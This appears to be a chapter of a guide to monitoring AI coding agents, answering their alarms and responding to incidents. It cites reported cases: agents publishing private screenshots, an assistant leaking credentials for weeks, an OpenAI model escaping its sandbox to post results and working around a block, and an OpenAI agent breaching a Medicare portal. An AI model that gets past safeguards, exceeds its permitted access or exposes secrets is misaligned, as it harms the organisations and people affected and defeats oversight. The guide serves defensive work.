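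A team has to monitor more than its own accounts to catch agents publishing data outside the normal routes. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes agents that needed to show reviewers images in private pull requests. GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach the images, so the agents put them in public repositories and linked to them. According to Glow, the security company that reported the leaks, 93% of the cases involved repositories under a developer's own username, which a team monitoring only the company's GitHub account would have missed. In one case, agents saved the workaround as a skill and many of them then used it for every development task, so an alert for new skills might also have exposed the problem.

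### The NordLayer case

In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported a slower leak that the security company NordLayer had found. A quality assurance engineer had asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords and credentials for the company's human resources and business intelligence systems.

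In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and sent its contents to an outside AI service, presumably the one that ran its model. Later, in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

An alarm for new network destinations would probably not have caught this, because the assistant had to contact its model in every session. An alarm triggered by reads of credential files would have gone off in the first session, but whoever answered it might have dismissed it because the project's own instructions directed the assistant to that file.

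A fake password in the file, like the fake secrets in the shop's tests, would have given a clearer warning. No task would have needed it, so the harness could have blocked any outgoing prompt that contained it, which would have revealed the problem in the first session. Keeping the GitLab token in a separate file would have prevented most of the exposure.

McKerchar suggests another check, which lists where each real secret may be sent and raises an alarm if it goes elsewhere. A team could avoid compiling the list by hand by treating the first observed use of each secret as legitimate, but in the NordLayer case that first use might have been the leak itself.

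NordLayer has a commercial interest in the story. Its monitoring product, AI Scout, observed the session in which the assistant admitted the leak, and TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* presents the product as a way to warn about or block sensitive prompts. The report of the leak doesn't name the affected company or the assistant, and it mentions no misuse of the credentials. The case shows how a leak can continue through weeks of routine work, but not how common such leaks are.

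### False alarms and who answers them

Suppose a hypothetical company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and each signal wrongly flags 0.5% of them. One signal produces five false alarms a day, and six produce about 30. At 15 minutes each, answering 30 alarms takes seven and a half hours. A person who does this all day will probably start skimming the alarms, as developers do with permission prompts.

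McKerchar advises running new network checks in log-only mode first to establish a baseline of normal behaviour. The team can then add alarms for large uploads and for connections to newly registered or uncategorised sites. But harmful behaviour can become part of the baseline. If the company in the NordLayer case had used those three weeks to set its baseline, it would have classed reads of the credential file as routine. Someone should examine the baseline before the team relies on it.

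The developer who started a session can resolve many alarms quickly because they know what they asked for. But they also want the task finished, and sometimes they are the one bypassing a rule. In a second NordLayer case, a company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from reading internal documentation. An employee asked whether a new access token would get around the block, and the token did.

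Alarms about credentials, live data and publication should therefore go to someone outside the task who has the authority to stop the session, with a deputy covering nights and weekends. The harness can pause the session after such an alarm until somebody answers. Pausing halfway through a deployment could break the shop, so the release job should first complete or reverse the step in progress.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a model

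OpenAI added this kind of pause after it had to withdraw a model from its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the internal model, which could work unattended for very long periods. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then opened a public pull request.

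OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several used it in record-setting submissions. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a check that had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because checking actions one at a time had missed the pattern. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let the session continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

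Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays, the share of actions caught or the false alarm rate. The model also doesn't always repeat its behavior in a replay, so the effect of the safeguards is hard to judge.

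Some of the missed actions were more worrying than their "low severity" rating suggests. In one, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Teams should rate a missed action by the harm it could have caused, because a similar attempt might succeed next time.

OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. This statement covers only what the company had noticed with that model. When it published the post, OpenAI didn't yet know that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June.

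### Responding to an incident

When an alarm turns out to be real, the team should work in this order:

1. Stop all the agent's sessions, any programs it left running, and any schedules or triggers that could start it again. Keep a copy of each machine's disk before deleting the machine.
2. Revoke every token the sessions could read, even if the log doesn't show the agent using it. Then check that each service rejects the old token, a step that would have exposed Cline's mistake.
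3. Preserve the logs, the session transcripts and the text the agent read. Some services delete records automatically, so export them straight away.
4. Find everything the agent wrote that could run or steer a later session.
5. Restore damaged files and data, using a backup that the agent could not reach.
6. Notify anyone outside the team whom the incident may have put at risk.

The first two steps should take minutes, and different people can work on the others at the same time. Notification is listed last because a complete account depends on the earlier work, but the team should send a first message as soon as it knows that an outsider may be in danger.

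Finding what the agent left behind usually takes the most care. The search should cover instruction files, skills, memory, harness settings, build scripts, caches, scheduled jobs and any accounts or keys the agent created, as well as comments and pull requests that other agents might read. The log gives a starting list, but it may be incomplete, so the team should also compare the files with a known good version. Cybernews reports that Apiiro found secrets in agents' memory files and handoff notes, so the search may turn up more credentials to revoke.

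If the team restarts the agent before removing a planted instruction, the agent could repeat the attack with the new tokens. Restoring a recent backup could also bring the instruction back. If an attacker changed an instruction file three weeks before the alarm, last night's backup contains the altered file. The team has to find the first harmful change and restore a backup made before it, or restore a newer one and remove the altered file by hand.

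### The cost of late notice

The Australian case shows what can happen when notification waits. An OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. The dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

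| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
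| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

For 29 days, OpenAI had a record of the breach while the agency that could fix the flaw knew nothing about it. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during that time. The agency then had to search logs almost three months old to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. An organisation that kept logs for only 60 days could not have made this check.

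OpenAI's email contained much of what the agency needed. It described the flaw, what the agent had read and a small test file the agent had created on the server, and it offered supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and said its method of notifying the government was unacceptable, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. A message to a named security contact, followed by a phone call, would probably have shortened the delay.

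The agency was also slow to act, shutting down the portal more than five days, including a weekend, after the email arrived. The known harm was small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that when the breach became public, Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information. The same delay could have done far more harm if the portal had held patients' records.

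OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. The company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that this monitoring had let it notify the state of New South Wales of another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). This is the company's own account, but an immediate alarm could plausibly speed up notification. OpenAI had taken 54 days just to find and record the Medicare breach.

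In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting this recommendation doesn't yet create a duty to report or set a start date. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

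A team can set its own notification deadline now. For example, it could promise a first notice within a day of learning that its agent may have affected someone else's system, even if the cause is still unknown. Privacy law may already impose a deadline if personal data has leaked.

### Narrowing, restoring and widening a permission

As soon as a team has reason to doubt a permission, such as a serious alarm or a gap in the logs, it should narrow the permission without waiting to learn the cause. It should also remove any permission that no longer has an owner or that the agent hasn't used for a month.

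Before restoring a permission after an incident, the team should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Does it know how the incident happened, or has it closed every route it can't rule out?
- Has it replaced the exposed credentials and removed everything harmful that the agent left behind?
- Do the restrictions hold when someone repeats the incident on a test copy?
- Would an alarm now reach a named person in time to limit the harm?

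It can then restore the smallest useful part of the permission for a few users, with closer monitoring and an expiry date.

Widening an agent's permissions requires a new assessment. The team should support its request with examples of work the agent couldn't do with its current permissions, such as releases that waited hours for approval. Before making the change, the team should also test the wider permissions on a copy of the system and practise restoring from a backup.

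A long period without incidents is only weak evidence that an agent can safely be given wider permissions, because most sessions contain no attack. After a year without incidents, the shop's team might let small code changes go live once they pass the tests, because the team can usually reverse them. It should still not give the agent permission to delete live data.
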